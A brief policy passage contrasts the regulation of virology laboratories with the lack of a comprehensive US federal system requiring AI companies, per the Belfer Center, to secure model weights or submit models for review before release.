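Virologists work under more regulation than AI developers, although pathogens have still escaped from laboratories. According to the Belfer Center, the United States has no comprehensive federal system that requires AI companies to secure their model weights or submit their models for review before release.
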